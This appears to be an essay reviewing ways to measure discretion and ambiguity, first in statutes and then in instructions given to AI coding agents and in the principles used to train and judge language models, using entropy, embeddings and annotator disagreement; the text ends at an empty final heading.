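Coding laws by hand is slow and depends on the coder's judgment. The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan instead used a statute's length as a proxy for discretion, assuming that longer laws leave less of it. In *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020) used software to parse the grammar of each sentence, including its subject and main verb, and to classify provisions by a set of rules. "The Governor shall act" counts as a delegation,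 "the Governor may act" as a permission and "the Governor shall not" as a constraint. A fourth category covers entitlements. They use the total number of provisions of all four types to measure how detailed a state's legislation is, and take more detail to mean less discretion.

Vannoni and colleagues applied this to the laws of all 50 US states from 1900 to 2000 to see what legislators did after civil service reforms made officials more independent and harder to dismiss. Legislation became more detailed, with about 15% more provisions, although the data are consistent with anything from roughly 1% to 30%. This supports the idea that legislators who lose control over officials try to regain it by writing more into the law.

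The software is better at finding delegations than constraints. Vannoni and colleagues compared its counts with a researcher's hand coding of more than 150 European laws. The two sets of counts shared 44% of their variation for delegations but only 6% for constraints. The hand coding of constraints may itself have been subjective, which could explain part of the weaker match.

A more detailed statute is not necessarily more precise. "The agency shall set reasonable rates" and "the agency shall set five-dollar rates" have the same grammar, and each counts as one provision. A legislature could add fifty provisions telling an agency to do whatever is "appropriate", and the measure would show the agency's discretion falling.

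Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, measure vagueness more directly, using the words themselves. They calculated what share of the words in state laws came from a list of vague terms, such as "appropriate", "feasible" and "undue". A second list contains "precatory" terms, such as "fair", "public" and "may", which suggest an open-ended request. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, to count the narrower and broader terms connected to each word. "Animal" has "dog" and "cat" below it, so a drafter who chose "animal" could have been more specific. "Orange" has both "fruit" and "colour" above it, so a reader may have to work out which one the drafter meant. Walters and Ash add the two counts and call the result polysemy, so their score mixes general words with ambiguous ones.

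They used these measures to test the claim that legislatures write more precisely when courts strike down broad delegations. Their data covered 1,668 state supreme court decisions and state laws going back to 1700. Of the 156 statistical tests in their main analysis, 14.7% were significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 10%. Their best estimate was that court decisions explained about 1.5% of the variation in delegation. Some results contradicted the claim. After 1950, when a court struck down a law following a long period without such rulings, the state's legislature then used more precatory words and, in the short run, more vague ones.

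Word lists would also handle "public interest" poorly. They would count the phrase as vague because it contains the word "public", so they would count "public library" too. And because the score is the share of a law's words that are on the list, one very broad clause in a long statute hardly changes it.

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Delegation Across Democracies*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) further trained models built for legal text, such as LegalBERT, to recognise provisions that delegate power. The models identified such provisions in landmark American laws with high accuracy, even with limited computing power. This could replace much of the hand coding behind an index like Epstein and O'Halloran's, but even a perfect detector would count the "public interest" clause as one delegation, however much discretion it leaves. Measuring breadth would require training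 a model on clauses labelled by how much each leaves open, and people would first have to agree on the labels.

### Asking the people who hold the power

An agency with a broad statutory mandate still has little practical freedom if the governor's office intervenes often. Smith and Yackee (2024), in *A new measure of US public agency policy discretion*, therefore base their measure on how state agency leaders perceive their own position. They define discretion as the area in which an agency can make major policy decisions independently of elected executives, legislators and interest groups. They used survey data and trigonometry to calculate that area for 8,955 state agencies between 1978 and 2018, then checked in several ways whether the scores behaved as a measure of discretion should.

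Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, built earlier measures of discretion from the survey responses of 6,000 agency heads. They argue that officials' perceptions are a critical measure of the discretion an agency actually has. That seems right for predicting what officials will attempt, since someone who believes a decision is off limits is unlikely to make it. Perceptions are less helpful for judging a statute's text, because a low score could come from precise wording, a hostile legislature or a timid director, and the survey can't separate these causes. Officials may also be wrong about how much the law allows.

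*Where Is Presidential Power?* measures the discretion of US presidents using outside experts' answers to similar questions, and finds more of it in foreign than in domestic policy. Presidents with greater discretion also took more unilateral actions. This is a useful check on the measure because it connects discretion scores to what presidents later did.

### Asking readers whether a text is clear

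A more direct approach is to show people a law and ask what it means. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. The students read ambiguous statutes with facts from real Supreme Court cases. In one case, the law gave a longer sentence to anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug offence, and the defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. The students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. They also had to set that preference aside and choose the better reading of the statute. Some judged its ordinary meaning, some its drafters' intent, and others what ordinary readers would think it meant.

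The students struggled to set their preferences aside. One case was about whether the seller of a pornographic video had to know that a performer was under 18 to be guilty. The share of students who thought the defendant's reading fitted the ordinary meaning better ranged from 16% to 89%, depending on which side they wanted to win. When students were asked what ordinary readers would think, the range was only 57% to 63%.

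In the four cases the paper analyses in detail, students' preferences and readings were both scored from 1 (for the defendant) to 4 (for the government). On average, students whose preference was one point closer to the government gave readings that were 0.53 points closer to it on the ordinary-meaning question, 0.48 points closer on the question about drafters' intent, and 0.21 points closer on the question about ordinary readers. These are correlations, so some students may have preferred an outcome because they thought the text supported it. However, that explanation is harder to reconcile with the large effect of rewording the question.

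An earlier study by the same researchers, *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), looked at judgments of clarity. It points out that calling a text ambiguous can mean either that the reader is unsure what it means or that readers as a group would disagree. If half of all readers are certain that "clean up" means delete and the other half are certain that it means archive, no reader is unsure, but the instruction is ambiguous in the second sense. Farnsworth and colleagues later summarised the results as showing that people with strong views about who should win were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous. This link was again weaker when the question was about an ordinary reader.

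This is a problem for anyone who wants to rate instructions after an AI agent has caused damage. A manager who blames the agent may insist that "clean up" clearly did not cover the deleted file, while the company that sells the agent may insist that it clearly did. Both would rate the instruction as clear. Professional training may not prevent this. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) describes a longstanding question of whether judges who cite dictionaries and rules of grammar are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or justifying an outcome they already prefer.

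A separate objection is that people use "ambiguous" for several different problems. Courts often apply the word to vague and general language too. A general term covers many things, but its boundary may be clear. "Appoint a US citizen to the board" is neither ambiguous nor especially vague, and most readers would call it clear, yet it leaves a choice among hundreds of millions of people. An instruction with an ambiguous word may leave only two options, but readers would probably rate it as less clear.

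A clarity rating is therefore a poor measure of how much discretion an instruction leaves, and it doesn't show which kind of gap needs fixing. Researchers could reduce the confusion by asking readers about specific actions, such as "May the agent delete a branch that nobody has touched for ten weeks?", instead of asking "Is this instruction clear?"

### Measuring clarity from how people use words

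Choi (2024), in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, separates two reasons why a judge might find a text unclear. The judge may lack information that would settle the meaning, or the text may be indeterminate, in which case more research into the language won't help. Choi tries to detect indeterminacy with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. An algorithm derives these lists from a large collection of text, called a corpus, and usually gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways.

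Treating each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, Choi measures how closely two words are related by the angle between their arrows. For words with embeddings **a** and **b**, the cosine similarity is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|).

A result close to 1 means that the arrows point in nearly the same direction. As Tobia (2024) recounts in *Algorithmic Interpretation*, a response to Choi's article, "vehicle" scores 0.794 with "car" and 0.095 with "crutches". Such scores provide a scale for applying a ban on vehicles in a park. Objects with high scores are clearly vehicles, those with low scores clearly aren't, and a court will have trouble with those in between.

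Choi compared the scores for fourteen objects with a survey in which ordinary people said whether each one was a vehicle. The scores and survey results were closely correlated (0.857). Trucks scored 0.688 and 97% of people called them vehicles, while canoes scored 0.199 and 45% of people did. The scale cannot identify borderline cases without the survey, because a score of 0.199 does not by itself show that people are almost evenly split.

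Choi applied the method to real disputes and found that the text was often indeterminate. For example, the scores were too close to call in *Nix v. Hedden*, the 1893 case about whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable for import duties. The scores also varied substantially between corpora, including large and reputable ones. Tobia thinks the case studies are too few to support Choi's broader conclusion about most real-world cases, but accepts that they show something surprising about the cases Choi examined.

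Tobia's main criticism is that comparing pairs of words ignores context. If a sentence describes a wheelchair as a useful "vehicle" for getting around a building with a broken leg, crutches seem to belong in the same category and a car does not, yet "car" scores as more similar to "vehicle" than "crutches" does. Combining words can also produce a meaning that the separate words don't have. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish, but it is neither the most typical pet nor the most typical fish. Tobia concludes that judges should not treat these scores as answers to questions of interpretation, though the scores may still help challenge the assumption that legal words have one stable ordinary meaning.

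Nyarko and Sanga compare word embeddings from different corpora to measure how much groups disagree about what a term means. A similar comparison could show whether programmers use "clean up" differently from other people, which would matter when a non-programmer instructs a coding agent.

### Scoring an instruction to an AI agent

Several of these measures fail on the instruction "clean up the old branches in our code repository". It has only one provision, so *D* in Epstein and O'Halloran's index must be either 0 or 1, depending on whether the coder thinks the provision delegates. The grammar software would find no provisions, because the command has no stated subject and no "shall" or "may". The score for vague words would be zero, because "old" is not on Walters and Ash's list.

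An index of delegation for AI agents would therefore need a unit other than the clause. Researchers could list the choices the agent has to make and count the materially different options left open for each. They would also have to count constraints in the harness, such as approval steps and spending limits.

The grammar-based method would need new rules for commands and everyday speech. Vannoni and colleagues warn that their rules would not work well on non-legal language. A word list would need terms that people use with agents, such as "recent", "unused" and "tidy", and a way to check context. If a team's standing instructions define an old branch as one untouched for 90 days, "old" is no longer vague, but a word counter would still flag it. Embeddings would need to represent whole instructions in context. Researchers would also have to survey the people who give such instructions to establish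 which scores are borderline.

Researchers could copy Smith and Yackee by asking an agent how much freedom it has, but they would need to check its answers against its actions. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, found signs that models are more cautious when asked to decide on a proposed action than when carrying out the task themselves.

Human ratings would be the easiest to adapt, because readers can judge an instruction to an agent as readily as a statute. They would need to see the same context as the agent, and ideally wouldn't know what the agent went on to do. Several people should rate each instruction so that disagreement between them can be measured. Raters should be asked what an ordinary principal would mean, given how much that framing helped the law students. Panels of AI models could rate instructions for less money, but changing the wording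 of a question can change their answers too.

Even a very good measure of wording would not predict what a particular agent will do. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested language models that made recommendations for groups whose members wanted different things. When told which rule to use for combining the members' preferences, every model applied it correctly. When the models could choose the rule themselves, Claude and Qwen moved towards the results that one rule would give, while GPT moved away from them in one experiment and barely changed in another. The models received the same grant of discretion, so a score based only on its wording would be the same for all of them.

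## Can ambiguity be measured by the spread of results an instruction produces?

Computer scientists have measured ambiguity by running the same instruction many times and seeing how much the results vary, rather than by scoring its wording. An instruction with several meanings should produce several different results, rather than much the same one every time. Most of this research uses small programming tasks, because a computer can easily check whether two programs do the same thing. In these studies, the spread usually grows when an instruction becomes more ambiguous. But it also grows when a task is hard, and it can be zero even when the instruction leaves a lot open.

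### From repeated runs to a number

Repeated runs differ because a language model picks each word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the likeliest word. To measure the spread, a researcher gives the model the same instruction many times from the same starting point, puts the results that do the same thing into one group, and computes the entropy over the groups. If *p* is the share of runs in a group, the entropy is

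*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Suppose a programmer makes ten disposable copies of a repository and its remote, and tells an agent to "clean up the old branches" in each. In five runs the agent deletes the branches from the programmer's own copy. In three it archives them there under labels, and in two it deletes them from the team's remote as well. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

*H* = (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1.737) + (0.2 × 2.322) ≈ 1.49 bits.

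*H* is easier to picture when converted to 2^*H*. In this case, 2^1.49 is about 2.8, so the result is as unpredictable as a choice among 2.8 equally likely outcomes. The number is below three because half the runs gave the same result. Ten identical runs would give zero bits, and ten different results would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten runs.

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar use the term semantic entropy for the spread of a model's outputs when they are grouped by meaning rather than wording. When the outputs are programs, researchers usually treat two as the same if they return the same results for the same inputs.

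### Using the spread on programming requirements

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the spread of results to decide when a model should ask a question before writing code. For example, the requirement "Write a function to sort a list of elements" leaves open whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system prompts a model for some test inputs and generates many more by making small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several programs, which the system runs on all the inputs. If their outputs differ, the system flags the requirement as ambiguous, which is equivalent to checking whether the entropy is above zero. It then gives the model one program from each group with matching outputs and prompts it to ask a question about how the programs differ.

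ClarifyGPT flagged as ambiguous 140 of the 427 problems in a standard set of short Python exercises. Ten people answered its questions about them, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. GPT-Engineer, which asks about every problem, ambiguous or not, reached 73.77%. However, the ten people could see each problem's tests and expected outputs, so their answers may also have helped with problems that were clear but hard. The experiment shows that extra information helps when programs produce different results, but not that the wording caused the differences.

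The gain also depended on how well the model asked its questions. In an automated version, where a model played the user, GPT-4's average over four sets of tests rose from 68.02% to 75.75% when its prompts contained three worked examples. Without examples, it rose only to 68.59%.

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove ambiguity without asking anyone for clarification. One exercise describes a function that "swaps case of all letters, replaces all vowels" with the letter two places later in the alphabet. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs for it. Two swapped the case of every letter and then replaced the vowels, while the other 18 swapped the case of the consonants only. This 0.1 to 0.9 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The description also contained examples, such as "test" becoming "TGST", and only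 the two minority programs matched them.

Their tool, SpecFix, chooses the largest group of programs that matches every example in the description. If no group does, it takes a program from the largest group and corrects it until it matches. SpecFix then prompts the model to change the description as little as possible so that it favours the chosen program over the others. Finally, it samples 20 new programs and keeps the new wording only if the entropy has fallen and the programs match the examples better. For the letter-swapping exercise, SpecFix put the part about vowels in a new sentence beginning with "Additionally", and every program was then correct.

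SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions across three sets of problems and four models. On those descriptions, the models' success rate rose by 30.9% in relative terms, a gain of 4.09 percentage points over all the descriptions. Descriptions rewritten for one model also raised the success rate of other models, by 10.48% on average. This suggests that many of the original descriptions were unclear in themselves, not just confusing to one model. On one set of problems, however, the versions rewritten for GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores of all three other models.

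Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples, not the entropy. Jia and colleagues tested versions of SpecFix that ignored one or the other. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and problem set, ignoring the examples reduced the improvement by 2.2 percentage points, and ignoring the entropy reduced it by 0.9. This matters for ordinary instructions, which seldom include examples. If someone types "clean up the old branches", SpecFix would have only the frequencies of the model's results, so it would rewrite the instruction to fit whatever the model already does most often. That would lower the entropy without establishing what the principal wanted.

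About 3% of SpecFix's changes made the results worse, mostly when the correct and incorrect groups were of similar size. Entropy is also highest when the groups are evenly split, so the tool is least reliable on the descriptions that look most ambiguous. Jia and colleagues' remedy is to let a person choose between two programs in close cases, which made up 10.8% of the changes.

### Does the spread rise when ambiguity does?

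*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matches clear instructions with ambiguous ones, which neither of the previous experiments did. Its task set, Orchid, contains 1,304 programming tasks with clear requirements and 5,216 ambiguous versions, four for each task. A language model wrote the ambiguous versions, and people spent more than 246 hours checking 1,312 of them.

The first version contains a word with two meanings, the second a sentence with two grammatical readings, and the third a phrase open to two interpretations, while the fourth leaves out a detail. Yang and colleagues call the fourth kind "vagueness", although it is closer to missing information. In one task with an ambiguous phrase, the program must remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it could return 1, 3, 5 by dropping every number that repeats, or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5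 by keeping one copy of each.

Yang and colleagues measure spread with a conflict rate instead of entropy. A model writes five programs for a requirement, and the conflict rate is the share of program pairs that differ on at least one test. The ten runs in the branch example make 45 pairs, of which 31 differ, so its conflict rate would be 69%. The table gives the average conflict rates on 164 Orchid tasks that people had checked.

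| Programs compared | Clear requirement | Ambiguous versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| All five models together | 30.6% | 36.5% |

Every conflict rate rose when requirements were ambiguous, so spread does respond to ambiguity. But spread was never close to zero for clear requirements, and no single threshold would work for all the models. A conflict rate of 17% is typical of a clear requirement for Claude 3.5 but of an ambiguous one for DeepSeek-V3. Pooling the models' results weakened the signal, because the models often disagreed with each other even when the requirement was clear.

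The spread of results can also fail to indicate ambiguity when tasks are too hard for the model. On a harder set of 164 tasks, CodeLlama solved only 6.2% of the clear versions at the first attempt. Its conflict rate was 50.1% for clear requirements and 47.6% for ambiguous ones. When a model already makes so many different mistakes on clear tasks, its results have little room to vary more on ambiguous ones.

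Orchid's figures for lost accuracy should be treated with more caution. Ambiguity lowered the six tested models' first-attempt success rate by 7.22 percentage points on average, but GPT-4 accounts for much of this, and the other five models lost about 4.2 points on average. On the tasks from one source, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points whichever kind of ambiguity they contained, while no other model lost much more than 10. Because GPT-4's drop was so similar across the kinds of ambiguity, it may have a cause other than ambiguity.

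Some of the loss may not come from ambiguity. One task originally asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and the ambiguous version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526 the tests expect 15, but most people would presumably multiply all four digits and get 180. A model that does the same follows the instruction as written but fails the tests.

Asking a model whether a requirement is ambiguous takes less computation than sampling many programs, but it worked badly when Yang and colleagues tried it with five of the models. About half of the requirements the models labeled ambiguous were the clear originals. Clear and ambiguous versions were equally common in each comparison, so labeling everything ambiguous would have done about as well, and Claude 3.5 nearly did that. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

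### Separating the wording from the model

A spread of results can come from an unclear instruction or from a model that doesn't know what to do. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, a paper first released in 2023, proposed a way to tell the two apart. A model writes several possible clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one would be that "this country" means the United States. The researchers add each clarification to the question in turn, collect repeated answers, and then pool the answers from all the versions. If *X* is the question, *C* the clarification and *Y* the answer, then

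*H*(*Y* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + average of *H*(*Y* | *X* with *C*).

The left-hand side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The middle term, mutual information, measures how much the clarifications shift the answer, which is the part of the entropy that comes from the wording. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the question has been clarified, and Hou and colleagues attribute it mostly to the model.

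Suppose "clean up" has two equally likely clarifications, "delete" and "archive". Given the first, the agent deletes the branches in 90% of runs and archives them in 10%. Given the second, it does the reverse. Pooling all the runs gives an even split between deleting and archiving, which has an entropy of 1 bit. After either clarification the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The wording therefore accounts for 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the agent instead deleted the branches half the time whichever clarification it received, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from the wording.

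Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, which people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. They used GPT-3.5 to answer the questions and GPT-4 to write the clarifications. They measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 54.9% of the time with ordinary semantic entropy and 71.7% with the wording part alone. On a second collection, which contains more obvious ambiguities in instructions, the figures were 66.0% and 81.3%.

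The first of these results is a serious problem for the simpler measure, because the total spread of a model's answers was hardly better than chance at showing which realistic questions were ambiguous.

The decomposition has its own weakness because it depends on the clarifications. When Hou and colleagues replaced the model's clarifications with the ones supplied with the collections, accuracy rose to 89.8% on AmbigQA and 96.7% on the second collection. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities are hard to spot. "What is the lowest # on the FM dial", for example, has different answers in different countries. If the model's clarifications don't include this difference, the question looks clear. The model also determines how much weight each reading gets, and a particular principal may consider some readings far less likely than those weights imply.

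Later research on code has used the link between ambiguity and uncertainty more often than it has separated ambiguity from difficulty. Jia and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues for the link, but SpecFix uses total entropy, so it doesn't distinguish an unclear description from a difficult one. Another line of research uses uncertainty to predict whether a program is wrong. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small coding models. Because sampling many programs is slow, they estimated semantic entropy from a model's internal state during a single run. The estimates correlated only weakly with whether the code was correct (−0.196 to −0.475). Rewriting programs whenever the estimated uncertainty was high lowered the success rate in five of six set-ups.

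These correlations would be a poor test of an ambiguity measure, because correctness and ambiguity are different. An agent may vary among several acceptable results, or it may make the same mistake every time.

### What changes the score besides the instruction

Task difficulty has a large effect on the spread. In the SpecFix experiments, average entropy before any rewriting was between 0.1 and 0.2 on two sets of simple exercises, and between 0.5 and 0.6 on programming competition problems. The four models solved only about 29% to 38% of the competition problems. These problems usually have detailed descriptions, so their difficulty is a likelier cause of the extra spread than their wording.

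The scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Mu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, Hou and colleagues used 0.5, and Jia and colleagues used each model's default, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose a single word determined which of the three branch outcomes occurred, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits, and would fall to zero at a temperature of zero, even though the instruction is the same.

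The number of runs also affects the measured spread, because a small sample can miss rare results. Jia and colleagues found that average entropy rose from 0.096 with five programs to 0.1123 with 20, and changed little after that. Missing rare results is a bigger concern with agents, because those results may be the harmful ones. If an agent deletes branches from the shared remote in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 60% chance that it won't do so in ten runs, and a 36% chance that it won't in 20. Agents are also slower and more expensive to run than short programs, and each run needs a fresh copy of everything the agent might change.

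The rule for grouping results can change the score even more than these settings. Grouping the ten branch runs only by which branches remain on the programmer's own machine may put all ten in one group, since archiving a branch under a label can also take it off the list. The entropy is then zero. Grouping them by the exact commands used might give ten different results, because the agent worked through the branches in a different order each time, and the entropy is then 3.32 bits. The entropy is 1.49 bits only if the rule separates deleting from archiving, and the private copy from the shared one.

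Researchers who work with short programs can partly avoid this decision by comparing outputs, but the test inputs still have to reveal the difference. For example, the two readings of "duplicate occurrences" give identical results on a list without duplicates. Mu and colleagues note that their method does not suit programs that take complex inputs, such as files, or that return no output. Much of what agents do has these features. When an agent changes files and sends messages, somebody has to decide which differences count, and that decision partly determines how ambiguous the instruction appears.

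### When every run agrees

A more basic objection is that results can agree even when an instruction is ambiguous, because a model may choose the same reading every time. Jia and colleagues report a case in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs from a description that said to remove "all connections that repeat" from a list of connections between points. This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. All 20 programs kept the first copy, so the entropy was zero and ClarifyGPT would have treated the description as clear. But the description included an example that required the other reading, so all 20 programs were wrong.

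In another of their examples, a description gives the "height" of a pyramid, which could mean the vertical height or the height along the sloping side. All 20 programs used the vertical height, but the description's own example required the height along the sloping side.

A score of zero can come from a precise instruction or from an agent's firm default, and running the same agent more times cannot show which. If an instruction permits four courses of action, an agent that chooses evenly among them scores 2 bits, while one that always archives the branches on the programmer's own machine scores zero. A developer could also lower the score by training an agent to be more consistent, without making any instruction clearer.

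Running several models helps reveal ambiguity if their defaults differ. For example, one model may always delete branches while another always archives them, and a researcher would see the disagreement only by comparing the two. But models that learned from similar text may share a default, and Orchid's results show that different models also disagree a good deal about clear requirements.

The method from Hou and colleagues handles this problem better, although they did not design it for this purpose, because each clarification pushes the model towards a particular reading. For the list of connections, the clarifications might be "keep the first copy" and "remove every copy". If the model followed both perfectly and they were equally likely, the wording part would be 1 bit, even though repeated runs of the original description gave zero. A gap like this would be good evidence that the model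 has a default, since it can act on either reading but always acts on the same one when given no clarification.

This still requires somebody to think of the other reading. If the same model writes the clarifications and the programs, it may miss the same reading both times. People who read the instruction can suggest readings that appear in none of the runs, and the entropy formula applies equally well to their judgments.

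## What does disagreement between readers of the same rules show?

AI developers give their models standing principles as instructions for every conversation. Principles like "be helpful" and "avoid harm" leave at least as much open to interpretation as "clean up the old branches". Researchers can gauge how much by asking several readers whether the same response follows the same principle. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) counts only two public sets of such principles that are official and up to date, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. It adds that OpenAI's has no "ground truth", meaning no list of correct verdicts, so researchers compare readers with each other.

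The readers also influence how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares the responses instead, using one randomly chosen principle each time. If the principles don't settle which response is better, the annotator decides, and the model may learn the annotator's habit as its default.

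### Consensus, conflict and indifference

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the annotators' latitude "alignment discretion". They measured it in two public datasets of human choices between responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF about avoiding harm. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or judged the two equal.

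A pair of responses shows consensus if at least one principle favours one response and no principle favours the other. In one example, "911" is a better answer than "You should call the emergency telephone number" under every principle that applies. A pair shows conflict if two principles favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. A pair shows indifference if no principle favours either response.

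The principles settle the choice between two responses only when they agree. When they conflict, as they did in roughly 15% to 20% of the pairs, they leave open which principle takes priority. Indifference resembles missing information, because no principle on the list addresses the difference between the responses. Adding principles would not simply reduce the annotators' discretion, since it would provide guidance on more pairs but also create more conflicts. Narrower principles would conflict less often but leave more pairs without guidance.

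### How annotators used their latitude

Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. An annotator's arbitrariness is

(consensus pairs where the annotator chose the other response) ÷ (consensus pairs where the annotator chose either response).

Tossing a coin would give 50%. The human annotators scored 28.9% on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The 28.9% figure is less damning than it looks, because those annotators never saw the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, which comes close to giving them discretion explicitly. An annotator who went against the "consensus" may have followed a sensible principle that was not on the list. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 are neutral.

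The comparison with language models is also uneven. Datasets like these rarely let people rate two responses as equally good, but the models were allowed to choose neither response, and the measure ignores the pairs where that happened. Models could therefore skip close cases that people had to decide.

GPT-4o scored below 1% on both datasets, but it had also judged what each principle favoured, so its score mostly shows that it agrees with itself. Its judgements also affect the other scores. If GPT-4o misapplies "reject cruelty", a person who applies it correctly counts as arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can take discretion.

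For conflicts, they measure which principle wins. They first calculate how often an annotator sides with each principle when two of them conflict, then give every principle a priority weight *w*, much as chess players have ratings. The weights are the ones that best fit

probability of siding with A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*_A − *w*_B)).

If reviewers of a coding agent sided with "don't lose work" over "keep the repository tidy" in 73 of 100 conflicts, the two weights would differ by 1. If they did so in 88 of 100, the weights would differ by 2. HH-RLHF's annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm. They sided with each principle in some conflicts and against it in others.

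Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated rankings about 50%.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy from people, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy from people, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
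| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but the language model trained with it did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was 69.0% before RLHF and 71.2% after. This suggests that developers can't assume a model will learn its annotators' priorities.

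However, people's priorities depended on the question they were asked. PKU-SafeRLHF also records which response people found more helpful and which they found safer. The ranking from the helpfulness answers differed from the general ranking by 25.6%, and the ranking from the safety answers differed from it by 32.1%. Changing the question therefore changed the human ranking about as much as replacing the people with GPT-4o.

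A model's measured ranking of values depends partly on which answers the questionnaire allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then to choose between actions in concrete dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. Allowing "equal" or "depends" in the abstract questions raised this to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few firm choices to rank the values.

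### Five readers of one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies single rules instead of lists. The researchers rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as commands beginning "Your response must". Five language models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) then read real chatbot conversations and answered yes or no to whether the response complied. The researchers measured ambiguity as the entropy of the five verdicts, using the same formula as for repeated runs. Each model always gave its most likely answer, so disagreement came from differences between the models, not from chance. A four-to-one split scores 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split scores 0.97 bits.

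For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They split on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81 bits, so many of the splits must have been three to two.

Much of this disagreement was probably about whether the rule applied. Most chatbot conversations have little to do with equality, and the models could not answer "not applicable". One reader might fail a soup recipe because it doesn't recognise any rights, and another might pass it because it doesn't deny any. The rewriting may have made this worse, because with Anthropic's originals a model chose whichever of two responses better fitted a principle, which is easier than deciding whether one response meets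 it.

He and colleagues also gave the five models 12 reading strategies based on the canons that courts use. When the models had to assume that a principle deliberately excluded whatever it didn't list, entropy on the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 bits. So some of the disagreement was about how to read rules in general. But no strategy reduced disagreement on every rule, and some slightly increased it on particular rules.

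### Why agreement need not mean less discretion

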